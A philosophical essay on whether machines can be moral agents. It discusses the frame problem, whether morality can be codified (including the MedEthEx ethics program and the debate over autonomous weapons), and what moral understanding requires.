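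People have no algorithm that settles in advance what is relevant. They learn to judge relevance from a great many cases, and a machine might be able to do the same, so the lack of such an algorithm does not show that machines cannot judge relevance. Stahl accepts much of this. He says that his argument applies to the computers of his time, and that it would hold in principle only if someone showed that computers will never understand meaning. He thinks a machine might come to understand meaning if it had a body and emotions, could learn, and grew into a community as children do. His argument is therefore partly a forecast about technology. Stahl also used it to predict that computers would not soon pass a "moral Turing test", a version of Turing's imitation game limited to conversations about morality.

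Stahl also demands too much when he says that a moral actor must completely understand the information at hand. A passer-by who pushes the old lady out of the skater's way does not know whether she has brittle bones or whether the skater could have stopped. He needs to understand only that she is in danger and that the road is clear.

### Dreyfus on bodies and purposes

Stahl says he reaches the same conclusions as Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised artificial intelligence research since the 1960s. Dreyfus explains in more detail why it helps to be in a situation. His example in *What Computers Can't Do* is betting on horses. A bettor can usually limit himself to facts such as the horse's age, past performance and jockey. But sometimes the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner.

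Dreyfus takes a further example from Charles Taylor, in which the jockey's mother died the day before. A program could contain the fact that people often do less than their best after a death in the family, but its programmers would probably not think to file this under horse racing, because it matters to so many other things. A bettor who sees the mother's name in the obituaries can realise at once that he should bet on another horse. He can do this because he wants to pick a winner and has a general sense of what it is like to try hard at something and what can get in the way.

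Dreyfus thinks this sense is a kind of know-how, like a bodily skill, and that nobody could write it all down as facts. Someone learning to drive follows rules slowly and awkwardly until her body takes over and she no longer needs them. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*, gives the example of a classroom, where people learn to attend to the chalk marks on the blackboard but not to those on the desks. If the room gets too warm, they open a window. They do not have to consider and dismiss the marks on the desks, as R2D1 would, because their needs and purposes have already determined what they notice.

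Marvin Minsky, an early leader of artificial intelligence, proposed giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objects that a program would need another description to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and then another to recognise when to use that one. He concludes that a machine could learn to act intelligently in the human world only if its program included a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background.

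The regress is a serious objection to programs that have to find the right description by following explicit rules, but it is less clear that escaping it requires a human body. In 1972 Dreyfus thought that understanding speech depended on the same kind of bodily anticipation, and he considered further progress unlikely on machines that would type out what people said. Phones now do this, so at least one of the abilities he tied to the body does not require one.

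His point about purposes is stronger. What is relevant depends on what someone needs or cares about, and a being that knew nothing about human needs would have no idea why the old lady matters more than the bird. But a being can know about needs it does not share. Someone born without the ability to feel pain can learn that a hot iron hurts other people, and a vet can know what frightens a horse. People may usually learn what matters to each other by having a human body and living a human life, but that doesn't rule out other ways of learning it.

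### From common sense to moral agency

The problem of relevance connects common sense with the epistemic condition. A being without common sense cannot reliably tell what is relevant in an ordinary situation, so it will be aware of the morally important consequences of its acts only by luck. If the previous section is right that a moral agent needs the capacity for this awareness, then moral agency requires common sense.

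The first step would be trivial if "common sense" meant the ability to tell what is relevant. If it means broad, mostly unstated knowledge, the step is informative but does not always hold. A chess program can do without such knowledge because the rules fix what can matter in a game. It never has to consider the weight of the pieces, which Dreyfus notes would matter to someone manufacturing chess sets. Dennett mentions an early robot called Shakey, whose surroundings were so simple that it could manage by considering every possible change.

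Few moral situations are as closed as chess. A parking attendant's work may look almost as simple, since a car is either on the yellow line or not, but the car on the line may belong to a doctor who is treating someone for a heart attack upstairs. To see that he should not have it towed, the attendant needs to know things about doctors, emergencies and parking rules that are probably not in his instructions. So the first step holds for beings that act in the ordinary world, where facts from outside a task can suddenly matter to it.

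One can also challenge the second step, because a being may rely on someone else's sense of relevance. The engineer's warning was enough to make the visitor to the chemical plant responsible, but only because she had to mention very little. She told him about the valve, but not that people need air or that he shouldn't push anyone into the machinery. A visitor without common sense would need a separate warning for every dangerous thing he might do, so the engineer would soon be listing them like a programmer writing frame axioms.

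### How much is enough, and where

Human common sense is patchy. People lock their keys in the car, and novice chess players overlook consequences they have enough information to work out. Dennett describes people who carefully plan how to move a piano, then get stuck on an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suggests that people avoid disaster less by planning well than by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and checking how things are going.

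Some writers argue that the frame problem is less daunting than it looks because people make mistakes too, and a machine need only do as well as people do. Fodor replies that this does not explain how people, or machines, decide what to leave out. His reply is fair if the aim is to explain intelligence. But to decide whether someone is a moral agent, we need to know only whether she can tell what is relevant well enough, not how she does it.

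Dennett's minimal goal for a sandwich-making robot is that it should be "surprised" if someone has glued the beer glass to the shelf. To be surprised, it must have expected something else, and that takes a good deal of knowledge about glasses and shelves. Similarly, a babysitter needs to know roughly how an evening with a baby goes, notice when the crying sounds wrong, and realise that this is a reason to go and look, but she does not have to foresee everything that could go wrong. A moral agent probably needs about this much common sense in the kinds of situation for which others hold it responsible.

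The requirement is tied to kinds of situation, so a person can meet it in one place and not in another. Suppose a woman who has just moved to Russia visits a recently widowed neighbour and brings her a dozen roses. She does not know that Russians give even numbers of flowers for funerals, and the neighbour starts to cry. It would be unfair to blame her for choosing twelve. But she is still a moral agent, because she would be to blame if she laughed at the neighbour's tears or brought another dozen after someone had explained the custom.

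The newcomer lacks local common sense but has plenty of the general kind. She knows that gifts carry messages, that grieving people are easily hurt and that tears may mean she has made a mistake, so she can notice that something is wrong, ask about it and learn. Dreyfus similarly thinks that people in very unfamiliar situations can still rely on some broader context that is familiar to them. He contrasts them with a Martian who shares no human purposes.

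On his first day on Earth, such a Martian might do terrible harm without knowing that it mattered. It would make little sense to blame him, but he could still be a moral agent among other Martians, whose needs he understands. If he then spent twenty years studying human beings and learned what hurts them, it would be much harder to excuse him, even if he still shared none of their purposes. Responsibility in a given domain therefore requires common sense, but being a moral agent does not require the common sense of any particular culture.

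### Systems that learn

Dennett's robots, and most of the programs that Dreyfus criticised, depend on facts and rules that someone wrote down for them. Cyc, a long-running attempt to build common sense this way, used huge resources with rather unimpressive results, according to *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*. Language models instead learn to predict text by adjusting billions of numerical settings, and in the process they pick up much that nobody stated as an axiom, such as that moving a plate also moves the turkey on it.

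A neural network does not have to search a list of separate facts and label each one as relevant or irrelevant, so it need not fail in the way R2D1 does. This weakens the arguments that rely on hand-coded programs. Dennett thought that programs based on stereotyped situations would go on behaving like insects until they could learn from their errors without a designer's help. However, some philosophers argue that the problem of relevance arises for neural networks too, and a system that avoids R2D1's mistake may still overlook the bomb. Experiments are needed to show how well current models pick out what matters.

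Even a model that always picked out what matters might not understand what its words mean. The symbol grounding problem, raised by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is the question of how the symbols in a formal system can have meaning for the system itself, especially if it has no senses or body. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) distinguishes this problem from the problem of relevance and notes that it is hard to say when a system has solved either one without shared scoring criteria.

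Stahl thinks a computer cannot tell what is relevant unless it grasps meaning. If a model reliably mentions the skater and leaves out the bird, then either it grasps some meaning or Stahl is wrong. His view of meaning makes it hard to say which. He agrees with Wittgenstein that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and he argues that a computer would have to take part in that use. Chatbots now use words in conversation with people every day. Stahl could reply that they do so without a body, emotions or an equal place among the speakers, but he would then need to show why understanding that the old lady is in danger depends on any of these.

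## Whether following moral rules is enough

The babysitter who stayed in the kitchen while the baby choked was following a rule that lacked an exception. If the parents had told her to stay out unless the baby was choking, she could have obeyed them and still done the right thing. So perhaps a being can do without common sense if someone else has written all the exceptions into its rules.

Codifiability is the thesis that a finite set of rules can capture what morality requires, and that anyone can apply those rules without further judgement. If it is true, a being that always follows the right rules will never do wrong. Otherwise, it will eventually meet a case in which its rules give the wrong answer.

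### The case for rules

A being that reliably applied correct moral rules would be better than most people in several ways. It would not let a friend off a fine that it would make a stranger pay, or skip a safety check because it was tired. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the values behind the rule of law favour letting machines administer and enforce the law, including the law of war. The people who do this now are biased and weak-willed, get exhausted, and cannot fully work out what their principles imply. MacIntosh thinks robots could do the job without these faults.

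Other people could also predict what such a being would do. Brad Hooker, who thinks morality consists of a fairly small set of general rules, argues that shared rules help people trust one another. Suppose a farmer asks her neighbour to help with her harvest this week and promises to help with his next month. He has good reason to agree if he knows she thinks promises always count for something. If she decides each time whether a promise matters, he can't be sure this one will still matter to her once her own crop is in.

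These advantages depend on having the right rules. A robot enforcing a segregation law would be more thorough than a half-hearted policeman, so the policeman's weakness of will would be preferable.

The simplest way to get the right rules would be to use a single principle that covers everything. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy that applies Jeremy Bentham's principle that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each action will give each person, from +2 to −2, and how likely this is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for everyone affected, and picks the action with the highest total. If visiting your aunt is very likely (0.8) to please her somewhat (+1), and going to the cinema is somewhat likely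 (0.5) to please you a great deal (+2), Jeremy picks the cinema, because it scores 1 and the visit scores 0.8.

Anderson and colleagues think a machine could follow this principle at least as well as a person with the same information. But they reject the principle because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They prefer the theory of W. D. Ross, who lists seven duties, such as keeping promises, making amends and not causing harm. Ross calls these prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds a person unless a stronger duty overrides it. He gives no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, and leaves this to judgement. Anderson and colleagues worry that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so they look for a procedure.

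### A medical adviser that learned its rule

Their program MedEthEx gives advice on one kind of dilemma. A healthcare worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. She can accept his refusal or try again to change his mind. The program considers her duties to prevent harm, benefit the patient, and respect his autonomy. The user scores each action from +2 to −2 on how far it satisfies or violates each duty.

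Nobody gave the program a rule for weighing these scores. Anderson and colleagues gave it the right answers to four cases instead:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The doctor should accept this.
- A patient refuses a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept this too, since so little is at stake.
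- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he does not have cancer. The doctor should try again.
- A man has a large growth on his face, and other people have repeatedly rejected him because of it. He refuses simple and safe surgery, having resigned himself to being an outcast. The doctor should try again.

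The program then searched for conditions that would give the right answer in all four cases. The rule it found is to challenge a refusal only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose a large benefit. It also covers the other 14 cases that the scoring allows.

In the cancer case, the scores are as follows:

| | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
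|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | +2 | −2 |

One condition the program learned is that an action is better than the alternative if it scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm and no more than 2 points lower on autonomy, whatever the difference in benefit. Trying again scores 2 points higher on preventing harm and 2 points lower on autonomy, so the program recommends it.

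The doctor believes the refusal is not fully autonomous, so accepting it scores only +1 for autonomy. Suppose she decides instead that the patient knows he is dying, and says he is free of cancer because he does not want to discuss it. Accepting the refusal now scores +2, so trying again scores 3 points lower on autonomy and no longer meets any of the learned conditions. The program then recommends accepting the refusal, even though nothing about the cancer or the chemotherapy has changed. The scoring allows nine combinations of harm and benefit, and in seven of them the program's recommendation depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous.

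Anderson and colleagues count a patient's decision as fully autonomous if he understands his situation well enough and is sufficiently free of both external constraints, such as a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, and values that will probably change. But applying these criteria takes a good deal of judgement. The religious patient's refusal counts as fully autonomous, although some doctors would call his beliefs irrational. The man with the growth thinks being an outcast is his lot in life, and his doctor puts this down to depression. In another man, the same belief might be hard-won acceptance. To tell the difference, a doctor has to know how people talk when they have given up hope, and listen to how this man talks.

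MedEthEx cannot tell depression from acceptance, but it doesn't need to, because it relies on its user for that judgement. It asks her questions about the case and turns her answers into scores. Anderson and colleagues built an adviser first partly because people can supply the information that ethical judgements need, which is hard for a machine to get. But they eventually want machines that follow ethical principles themselves, and a machine doing the doctor's job would have to tell depression from acceptance itself.

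### Exceptions that nobody foresaw

In his discussion of equity in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that gaps in rules are unavoidable because laws have to be general, and in some matters no general statement is correct in every case. A lawmaker therefore settles for what is right in most cases. When a case comes up that the lawmaker did not foresee, an equitable judge corrects the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

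In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a now well-known example, a rule against taking vehicles into a park, to argue that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by doubtful cases. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. A judge has to decide whether the rule should cover them. On Hart's view, applying a rule requires this kind of judgement only in the doubtful cases.

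Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on what a rule is for. He imagined local patriots who want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck works perfectly, so it is as clear an example of a vehicle as any. But most people would doubt that the rule was meant to keep it out, because they assume its purpose is to keep the park quiet and safe. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who has nodded off, sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled down on a bench with a blanket and a pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Someone who knew only what "sleep" means would fine the passenger and let the other man go.

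A defender of Hart can say that the rule does forbid the memorial, but that the council should grant an exception. This may be the best way to run a park, since people need to know what is allowed and officials should not rewrite rules whenever they like. But the defender then concedes that the rule does not settle what the council ought to do. In morality, the only question is what someone ought to do, and there is no council that can grant exceptions.

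The council could also add the exception to the rule. It would then need others for ambulances, wheelchairs and the gardener's van, and a second rule on how big a memorial may be and whether its engine may run. Even if the list eventually ended, each exception would contain words of its own, such as "memorial" and "ambulance", and someone would have to decide what they cover.

### A rule does not fix its own application

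In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argues that no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows. He takes from Aristotle the idea that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He thinks that however carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases.

Many people feel that good moral judgment must still follow a rule. If a kind woman comforts one friend, leaves another alone and tells a third to pull himself together, and she is right each time, it seems she must be following a formula, even if she cannot state it. Otherwise it is hard to see how she could be consistent.

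McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way as before. The teacher can explain "add 2" with another rule, but the pupil could misunderstand that too. At some point the pupil simply has to see what counts as going on in the same way, as other people do. So even in arithmetic, consistency does not come from a formula alone, and the kind woman can be consistent without having one.

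This is a good answer to people who think that consistency requires a formula, but it does not show that morality has no formula. "Add 2" is a clear rule, and a pocket calculator can apply it past 1,000. If Wittgenstein's point were enough to make morality uncodifiable, it would make addition uncodifiable too. McDowell therefore needs his other claim, that any moral code would go wrong somewhere, and he relies mostly on that claim seeming plausible to an unprejudiced reader.

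Hard cases give McDowell some further support. *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a lecture handout, explains his argument in terms of a "deductive paradigm", on which people always reach moral conclusions by applying principles. Two people who disagree about whether to tell a dying man that his son is in prison may run out of reasons, until one of them can only say, "You just don't see it." On this paradigm, at least one of them has not been clever enough to work out what the principles imply. McDowell thinks it is more natural to say that the case is hard and that no principle settles it. But someone who thinks morality can be codified can say that the reasons for and against telling the man are equally strong, or that the two people disagree about how he will take the news. A hard case therefore counts against a code only if there is a right answer and the code does not give it.

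### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell. He thinks that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one situation and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another, a view he calls holism about reasons. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I find out that you stole it from the library, having borrowed it from you gives me no reason at all to return it to you. The fact that someone will enjoy an act usually counts in its favour, but a boy's pleasure in squashing worms makes the act worse.

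The opposing view is atomism. Donnan (2008), in *Philosophical Society's Members' Day 2008*, gives Dancy's definition, on which a feature that is a reason in one case must be a reason for the same side in every other. An atomist could say that borrowing the book from you still counts in favour of returning it to you, but the library's claim is stronger. This seems less natural, because most people would not feel even slightly torn about taking the book back to the library.

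Dancy concludes that moral thought does not depend on principles, a view called particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes a strong version, on which there are no defensible moral principles, from a more cautious one. On the cautious version, there may be some principles, but a morally sensitive person does not need them and would use them at best as crutches.

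Particularists therefore claim more than that people should pay attention to details. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* under the same title, complains that a surprising number of writers confuse particularism with this weaker claim. Almost every moral philosopher agrees that circumstances matter and that people should not decide moral questions mechanically. Ross, for example, thinks a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, but he does not look for exceptionless principles about what to do when duties conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he seems to be a generalist about prima facie duties and a particularist about overall duty. Berker, in *Particular Reasons*, explains that philosophers who accept several basic principles hope to leave room for judgement in applying them. Particularists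 think even the search for such principles is futile, however many one allows.

If Ross is right, morality cannot be codified even if Dancy is wrong about holism. A code has to settle what to do, but on Ross's view someone still has to weigh the duties when they conflict.

Holism may also be compatible with codifiability. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that a principle can state how a reason depends on its context. For example, a principle might say that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless the pleasure is sadistic. This principle applies to every case, but it makes pleasure a reason only in some. Bentham's principle goes further, because it gives the fact that I promised no fixed force of its own. Keeping a promise is right when it produces more pleasure than the alternatives and wrong when it produces less. Jeremy can still apply this principle with a few multiplications.

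A generalist can also say that my reason for returning the book was that it belonged to you, or that you had a right to have it back, rather than that I borrowed it from you. When I discover the theft, this reason disappears, so I don't need to suppose that any reason has changed its force. Dancy would look for a case in which even ownership does not count, such as a man who wants his gun back so that he can shoot his wife. The generalist can then describe the reason more carefully again, and it is hard to know in advance whether Dancy would run out of counterexamples before the generalist ran out of better descriptions.

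Garrett Cullity takes a position between the two, called weak particularism, in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*. He thinks that context can change whether some considerations count for or against an act, but that others always count the same way. For example, pleasure might count for one act and against another, while cruelty might always count against. Weak particularists cannot defend the reasons that vary by arguing that all reasons depend on context, so they have to explain why some do and others don't. On this view, a moral code could contain some firm principles, but it would be incomplete.

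Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give another argument that morality has a pattern. Children learn words such as "unfair" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases in ways that other people recognise as correct. This would be a miracle if unfair acts had nothing in common. A particularist can reply that the acts have their unfairness in common, and that nobody could describe the pattern without using a moral word. In that case a person could learn the pattern from examples without being able to write it down, and perhaps a machine could too.

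### Whether machines can only follow codes

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser use the case against codifiability to argue that machines cannot make moral judgements. Their 2015 paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, is about weapons that choose their own targets. Critics of these weapons often say that they cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, but engineers may one day fix that. Purves and colleagues want an objection that would still hold if the technology were much better. In outline, their argument is:

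1. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
2. A machine can only follow a code.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot make moral judgements.

They add that whoever decides to kill people in war must be capable of moral judgement, and conclude that there is a serious moral objection to letting machines decide.

They support the claim that moral judgement cannot be codified by citing McDowell, Dancy and several philosophers who are not particularists but think that applying a principle takes judgement. They leave open what judgement requires, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's views about particular cases until they fit together. They think no machine could meet this requirement, whatever it is, partly because of Dreyfus's argument that a list of instructions cannot replace what people know tacitly. They admit that they may be mistaken, but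 if they are right, no future improvement in technology will give machines moral judgement.

In *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher objects that the writers he is criticizing spend little time on the claim that machines can only follow written rules. A programmer can have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases. In theory, engineers could also copy the workings of a human brain in a computer, and then nobody would have to write down any moral principles. Danaher also thinks it is unwise to claim that machines will never be able to do something, since such claims tend to turn out false. Semler similarly replies that if the problem is that morality can't be fully written down as rules, it is a problem with how people program machines, and a machine might deliberate much as people do without following a rulebook.

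The argument seems to confuse two kinds of code. Every computer follows instructions, but the instructions that run a neural network specify which numbers to multiply and add. They contain no moral principles and don't refer to promises or pain. So a machine can follow its instructions without following a moral code.

Purves and colleagues could reply that the trained network as a whole is still a code, because it is a finite set of instructions that produces an answer to any case. If morality is uncodifiable in this very broad sense, no network will always get it right, but it is doubtful that any person could either. A human brain is also a finite physical system. Unless it does something that no computer could imitate, some very long set of instructions would give the same answers as the wisest person who ever lived. The examples of the truck and the stolen book give no reason to think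 that brains are special in this way, because they are about rules that one person could write down and hand to another. Moral judgement may well be uncodifiable in that narrower sense, but a machine that learns does not need such rules.

However, learning from examples is not always enough. MedEthEx also learned from examples, but it learned only how to weigh three scores. Anderson and colleagues had already decided that harm, benefit and autonomy mattered, and the doctor sets the score for each. A machine without a moral code would also have to learn which features of a case matter, and it could easily learn the wrong ones. If all the patients with religious objections in its examples happened to be old, it might learn to accept refusals from old patients.

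Danaher also discusses whether a machine might be better than a soldier even if it cannot make moral judgements. He imagines a soldier who knows when it is right to attack but is slow and easily confused, and picks the wrong target 20% of the time. A machine that cannot act on moral reasons picks the wrong target 5% of the time. It is hard to insist on sending the soldier, especially if one imagines living in the village they are approaching. Purves and colleagues concede that machines might make fewer mistakes about the facts and carry out their decisions better. Their remaining objection is that the machine would not be acting for the right reasons, even if it had a complete and correct moral code.

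### Recognising which case one is in

If morality can't be fully captured in rules, a being that only follows rules will sometimes do wrong, but it doesn't follow that the being is not a moral agent. A man who believes that lying is always wrong may tell a murderer where his friend is hiding. People will blame him, because he could have seen what the murderer would do with the answer and realised that he should not give it. A being that could never notice when its rules were leading to disaster would have a better claim to be exempt from moral responsibility altogether than to be excused for a particular act.

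Suppose instead that morality can be codified, and that someone has written down every moral principle with all its exceptions. A being that has the list still needs to know which entry applies. Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following the laws of war is much harder for a machine than people tend to think, because the rules are of many kinds, the meaning of their words varies, and applying them takes what he calls global reasoning. A soldier may know that he must not shoot someone who is surrendering, and still have to decide whether a man walking towards him with one hand raised is surrendering, waving, or shielding his eyes. Hooker, who defends rules, agrees that it can take sensitivity, imagination and judgement to see whether a rule applies.

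A defender of codes could add rules for recognising cases, such as a rule for when a raised hand means surrender. But each of these rules would need further rules for recognising when to use it, which is also Dreyfus's objection to Minsky's descriptions of birthday parties. The defender would have to keep adding rules until they mentioned only things that a camera or microphone could detect, and the rules would run into the frame problem.

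Perhaps someone could finish such a code, but to use it, a being would have to tell surrender from a greeting, depression from acceptance, and a memorial from a parked truck, and see when each difference mattered. A being that could do this would have contextual understanding, or at least be able to do everything that contextual understanding allows. A code short enough for a person to write down leaves these judgments to whoever applies it. If the parents had told the sitter to go in only if the baby was choking, she would still have had to know what choking sounds like.

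## What it takes to understand a moral reason

A babysitter who knows what choking sounds like can still fail to help a choking baby. She may recognise the sound but see no reason to get up, or see the reason and stay in her chair. She may also go in only because she is following the parents' list of instructions, with no idea why it includes choking but not hiccups. The baby is then safe, but it is less clear how much credit the babysitter deserves.

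Semler distinguishes the abilities that these sitters lack. In her example, Aleks has two paths home, and taking the quick one will injure a bystander. Noticing this takes what she calls sensitivity, whether he sees the bystander himself or someone phones to warn him. Counting the injury against that path is a further step. A clerk might tick "ethical issue" on a form and then choose the cheaper plan without giving the issue any weight.

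Aleks must also be able to adjust his actions to the reasons, an ability Semler calls regulative control. In her example, someone dividing money between two people would divide it differently if she learned that one had stolen from the other. Similarly, Aleks should be willing to take the quick path if the bystander walks away. If he has merely learned never to take it, he will injure nobody, but his choice won't depend on whether anyone is there.

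Semler holds that these three abilities make up reasons-responsiveness and that moral understanding is a further ability. She compares her rulebook follower, who weighs moral reasons without understanding them, to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions for matching symbols he cannot read.

### Six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills gives a more exact account of understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She lists six abilities that a person needs in order to understand why something is so. Suppose Marta, a landlord, paints over a patch of damp before showing a flat to a tenant. This was wrong because she hid something he needed to know before deciding whether to rent. If Marta understands why it was wrong, she can do the following:

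1. *Follow someone else's explanation.* A friend says that the tenant would not have agreed to the rent if he had seen the damp, and Marta sees what this has to do with her.
2. *Explain it in her own words.* She says, "I tricked him into taking it."
3. *Get from the reason to the conclusion.* If she hears only that a landlord hid something the tenant needed to know, she can conclude that this was probably wrong.
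4. *Do the same in a similar case.* If she hears that a car dealer turned back a mileage counter to make a car look newer, she can conclude that this was probably wrong too.
5. *Get from the conclusion to the reason.* If she hears only that she should not have painted the wall, she can work out that the problem is the damp and not the colour.
6. *Do the same in a similar case.* If she hears that an employer was wrong to advertise a temporary job as permanent, she can work out that someone might have given up a secure job for it.

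Someone who had memorised the friend's explanation without understanding it could probably get through much of this list, but would struggle with the car and the job. In her thesis, Semler therefore treats performance in new situations as evidence of understanding.

New cases can also test contextual understanding. Suppose Marta had shown the tenant the damp, and he had asked her to paint over it until the builders came. The wall would look the same, but she would have done nothing wrong. Now suppose an estate agent arranges every viewing for the hours when the drummer next door is at work. The agent uses no paint and tells no lies, but has done much the same thing as Marta did in the original case. Someone who has only learned that landlords should not paint before a viewing will get both cases wrong. A tester can therefore check whether the person's verdict changes with the one fact that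 matters and stays the same when only irrelevant facts change.

Passing such a test should be harder than exercising Hills's fourth ability, which starts from a relevant fact that someone else has already found. Outside philosophy, a person comes across the drummer's working hours along with the age of the boiler, the price of parking and the colour of the front door, and has to notice that the hours matter.

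### Knowing why and knowing what to do

A person might have all six abilities and still not see what to do. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) describes a hedge fund manager who buys the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raises the price. He knows this is wrong and can explain why, since he could never justify the price to patients who can no longer afford it. But he believes he should do whatever makes the most money, so he does not treat the wrongness of his plan as a reason against it.

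Dishaw thinks the ruthless manager's problem is partly a failure to understand, not just a lack of concern. He compares him with a weak-willed manager, who concludes that he should not raise the price and then does it anyway. The weak-willed manager has only a problem of motivation, but the ruthless one never draws the conclusion. The ruthless manager could answer that he sees why other people draw it and thinks they are mistaken. His case still shows that someone can explain a wrong without treating it as a reason. The man with the rulebook shows that the reverse is also possible, since he gives reasons their weight but cannot explain them.

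Dishaw also thinks a person can understand a good deal about a situation and still reach the wrong verdict. Anna, a journalist, is leaving for a dangerous region and decides to lie to her family about it so that they won't worry. Suppose she ought to tell them the truth. Then she cannot understand why lying is right, because it isn't, or why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe it is. But she has treated the dishonesty of her plan as a reason against it and her family's worry as a reason for it. Her colleague Xavier knows just as well why it is usually wrong to make people anxious, but he is so excited about the trip that his family's feelings play no part in his decision. Anna understands her situation better than Xavier understands his. A moral agent needs to be able to recognize the reasons Anna recognizes, but it would be too much to require that the agent always weigh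 them correctly.

Wallach and Vallor set a much higher standard, requiring a holistic, integrated and embodied grasp of moral life. It might not be enough for Marta to connect the damp with the mileage counter. She would also have to see how honesty is connected to trust, money and friendship, and know from living among other people what it is like to find out that someone has cheated you.

Semler doubts that most humans would pass, because people often rely on moral intuitions and find their own judgements confusing, and even philosophers struggle to make their ethical views fit together. This is a good objection to requiring that moral understanding be holistic and integrated. It is a much weaker objection to requiring that it be embodied, because people with muddled moral views have still scraped their knees and been left out of games. Whether a moral agent needs experiences like these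 doesn't depend on how well its views fit together.

### Huckleberry Finn

An example Nomy Arpaly takes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* gives one reason to doubt that moral agents need to understand their reasons. Huck, a boy brought up among slaveholders, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never harmed Huck, so he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. As he leaves, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has. Two armed men then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. He says white, and lets them think there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he feels bad, because he is sure he has done wrong.

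Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise. On her account, a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if she does it for the reasons that make it right. Protecting Jim is right because he is a human being with as much claim to freedom as anyone. Huck could not say this, but after their time together on the raft he responds to Jim as a person and a friend.

By Hills's standard, Huck does not understand why it is right to protect Jim, because he thinks it is wrong and so could not explain why it is right. If he deserves praise for protecting Jim, then a person can deserve praise for an act without understanding why it is right. But Huck understands a good deal about other moral matters. He could explain why it is mean to betray a friend, and he knows what the two men will do if they find Jim. His case is similar to that of Alessandra, who may be to blame for leaving the dog in the hot van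 even though she forgot about it. Both cases suggest that a moral agent need not use its understanding on every occasion, but they don't show that a being with no moral understanding could be responsible for anything.

Paulina Sliwa (2016) rejects Arpaly's test and argues that an act has moral worth if and only if the person does it out of concern for doing what is right and knows that it is right. Huck doesn't know that lying to the men is right, so it seems to follow that his lie has no moral worth. This is hard to accept, because a boy who handed Jim over with a clear conscience would surely be worse. But Sliwa's condition is easier to meet than Hills's in one way, since a person can know that an act is right because someone trustworthy told her so.

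In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks Hills's list is too narrow, partly because Hills confuses understanding with being able to put it into words. An experienced nurse may hear a colleague joking with a patient and know at once that the joke is cruel, without being able to say what is wrong with it. If she can tell cruel jokes from kind ones with patient after patient, it would be strange to say that she doesn't understand cruelty.

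This brings Sliwa's view closer to Hills's than it first appears. Someone who knows that one particular joke was cruel only because the ward sister told her so does not yet have the nurse's ability. She must also be able to judge new jokes correctly, as Hills requires. Sliwa and Hills mainly disagree about whether she must also be able to explain her judgements. Sliwa is probably right that she need not, because requiring an explanation would exclude many people whom everyone holds responsible.

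### Rulebooks and perfect advisers

The main reason to think understanding matters is that people who do without it seem to deserve less credit. In Hills's example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it may be wrong. Instead of thinking about it, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she believes him. Forming a moral belief purely on someone else's word is called moral deference. Many philosophers find something wrong with it, though they wouldn't object if Eleanor relied on her friend to tell her when a train leaves.

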